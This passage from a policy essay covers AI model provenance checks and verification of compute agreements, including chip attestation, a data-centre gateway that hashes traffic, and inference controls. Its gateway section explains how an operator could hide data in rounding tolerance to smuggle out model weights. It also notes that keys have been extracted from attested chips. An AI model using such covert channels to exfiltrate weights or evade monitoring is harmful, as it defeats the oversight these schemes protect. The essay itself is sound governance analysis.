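| Downloaded an American company's model and left it unchanged | Hashes that match the maker's signed list | Whether the maker started from someone else's weights |
| Fine-tuned an American company's model | A signed statement with the parent's hash, and weights to compare | The parent's own ancestry |
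| Trained its own model from random weights | Records from the training run, or a comparison with known Chinese models | Whether the records are complete, or whether an unpublished parent exists |
| Buys answers through an API | The supplier's statement | Which model the supplier's servers run |

An American maker's name would not be enough to establish where a model came from, since NVIDIA built some of its Nemotron models from Qwen weights. NVIDIA discloses this, but another maker might not.

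The contractor's best option is to give an independent tester access to its weights. Renaming a model does not affect an exact weight test, and fine-tuning often doesn't either. A match would be strong evidence of shared ancestry, but finding no match would rule out only the models compared. Somebody would have to maintain a library of Chinese models, which could not include a parent model that its maker never released. A contractor that kept no training records may have no other evidence to offer.

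The rule would also have to define what counts as a Chinese model. For comparison, the European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one if the modification took more than a third as much computing as the original training. VentureBeat understood that Kimi accounted for a quarter of the total computing behind Composer 2. If so, Cursor used three times as much computing as Moonshot, which is nine times the threshold, and the EU would probably treat Composer 2 as Cursor's own model. Under a strict ancestry rule, it would still be a derivative of Kimi, however much further training Cursor did.

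The European guideline determines who must write the documentation, so it makes sense to base that on who did most of the work. The chairmen worry about what a derivative might inherit, such as hidden behaviour, and the amount of further training is a poor guide to whether that has been removed. A ban based on ancestry is therefore easier to defend as a precaution than on the grounds that every derivative is dangerous.

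Distillation would be the hardest case. If the rule covered any training on a Chinese model's answers, few contractors could show that they complied, because text collected from the web probably contains some of those answers. A ban limited to inherited weights would be much easier to enforce, but it would allow an American company to copy a Chinese model's behaviour by distilling it.

### Checking agreements between states or rival firms

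An agreement between governments would be harder to check than a federal contract, because either side could use a state's resources to cheat and neither would want to show the other its models.

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* set out an early scheme for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a record of the weights in the chip's memory, and the chip's owner would keep a training transcript for every run. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips and require the owner to account for each saved record with a transcript that the inspectors could check. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile chips.

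The number of chips to inspect depends on the share that took part in the forbidden run. If f is that share and inspectors choose n chips at random, the chance of including at least one is approximately:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of a country's chips took part in a training run, inspecting 299 chips at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that did. If 0.1 per cent took part, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. Both figures assume that every chip involved still holds a record of the run.

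Under Shavit's scheme, the chip attests which weights it held, and the owner provides a transcript of how they were trained. Inspectors have to trust the chip's built-in software and its maker. The paper proposed a design but left the problem of reliably checking transcripts unsolved. Researchers have since replayed some training steps exactly, but only on models far smaller than the ones governments would worry about most.

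Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose to monitor the building instead of the chips. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published their design in April. All data entering or leaving a data centre would pass through a gateway:

1. The gateway clears or overwrites parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing reveals as little as possible.
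2. It hashes the packets' contents and sends the verifier only the hashes.
3. The data centre's operator, who is the prover, stores the original data.
4. The verifier later picks some hashes, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a separate, secure facility.
5. That facility repeats the computation and checks it against the agreed rules without showing the data to the verifier.

The design covers the first three steps, and the challenges depend on a verification facility that others would have to develop.

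The gateway attests to what crossed the boundary, and neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. Passive optical splitters give the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that it contains only hashes. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to a string of bits before either reveals its own. If the operator's bits are 1011 and the verifier's are 0110, the gateway writes 1 in each position where they differ and 0 elsewhere, which gives 1101. Neither side can control the result, because each commits to its bits before seeing the other's.

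The main weakness is in the model's answers. A verifier who repeats a computation has to tolerate small rounding differences, and an operator could conceal data within that tolerance. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the hidden capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. For a centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, an operator could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which the centre runs at full capacity and the operator controls all the output. Exactly repeatable computation would remove most of the operator's ability to smuggle data out.

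The gateway also cannot detect a forbidden computation whose results stay inside the building, and it does not limit hidden messages coming in. The design assumes that inspectors have found every other way for data to leave. The team has simulated the device in software but has not built it. The simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other researchers have built hardware that does part of this work at that speed, and the team expects that a small group of engineers could produce a demonstration in a few months.

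*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) considers controls on inference, the running of a finished model. Laws that apply only above a certain amount of training computation do not account for abilities that a model gains when its operator lets it reason for longer or connects it to software tools. The September paper rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology.

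That count overstates how ready the field is. A top rating means the basic technology is in commercial use, not that a regulator could rely on it against someone trying to cheat. Ansari finds none of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are also one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two.

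Rival firms in the same country would have an easier task than rival governments, because they could agree on an auditor and a court could punish a company that lied to the auditor. Ansari's more favourable ratings assume a cooperative operator, so they are more relevant to these firms than to a treaty between states that expect each other to cheat.

### Should attestation be compulsory?

The Trump administration has considered a much lighter approach than the House chairmen's. Companies such as Airbnb would have to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story from 18 November in The Jerusalem Post. The aim would be to discourage use of these models without a new restriction that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support within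 the administration.

Disclosure is cheap, and even a short public statement gives customers something to rely on and journalists something to test. Legal penalties add a reason to tell the truth. But penalties deter a dishonest company only if it expects to be caught. Suppose a company would gain $50 million by concealing its model's parent, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of discovery. Ignoring the damage to its reputation, the fine would have to exceed $500 million:

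$50 million / 0.1 = $500 million

SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and the reports it requires don't have to name a parent model. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover would reach $500 million only for a company with annual turnover of at least about $17 billion. Better ancestry tests would help by raising the chance of discovery. If that chance were 90 per cent, a fine of about $56 million would be enough. Penalties are less likely to deter false claims about training data, because outsiders can seldom disprove them.

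The best argument for compulsory records is that companies cannot create them after a dispute begins. Voluntary adoption has also been slow, as the 2023 count of signatures on software registries showed.

The time and hardware a developer needs depend on the kind of record required. Signing a list of file hashes, including the hash of any parent model, takes little time, and a student could do it. Training in an enclave is somewhat slower than usual and requires chips that support it, which consumer graphics cards generally don't. Training that anyone can repeat exactly on different hardware can take several times as long. A large company could manage much of this, but a volunteer who releases models for free might stop releasing them. Exemptions like the one in the AI Act would protect such developers but leave gaps in the recorded history of any commercial model built on their work.

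Secrecy is a stronger objection to public disclosure than to cryptographic records. xAI's complaint about trade secrets would have less force if a law required the company to make a dated cryptographic commitment to its list of datasets and parent models, and to reveal the list only to a regulator or a court. The list could still be incomplete, but the company could not change it without detection after somebody sued.

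A law that required hardware attestation would also give Intel, AMD and NVIDIA a lot of influence, because they would control the keys and certificates behind the records. Researchers have already extracted keys from machines they had physical access to. A developer using another maker's chips would need an equivalent system that regulators accepted. Foreign governments would have little reason to trust three American companies. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of chip manufacturing that found no single check sufficient against a highly capable adversary. Their gateway does not need a chip that both sides trust, but both would have to accept inspectors around the building.
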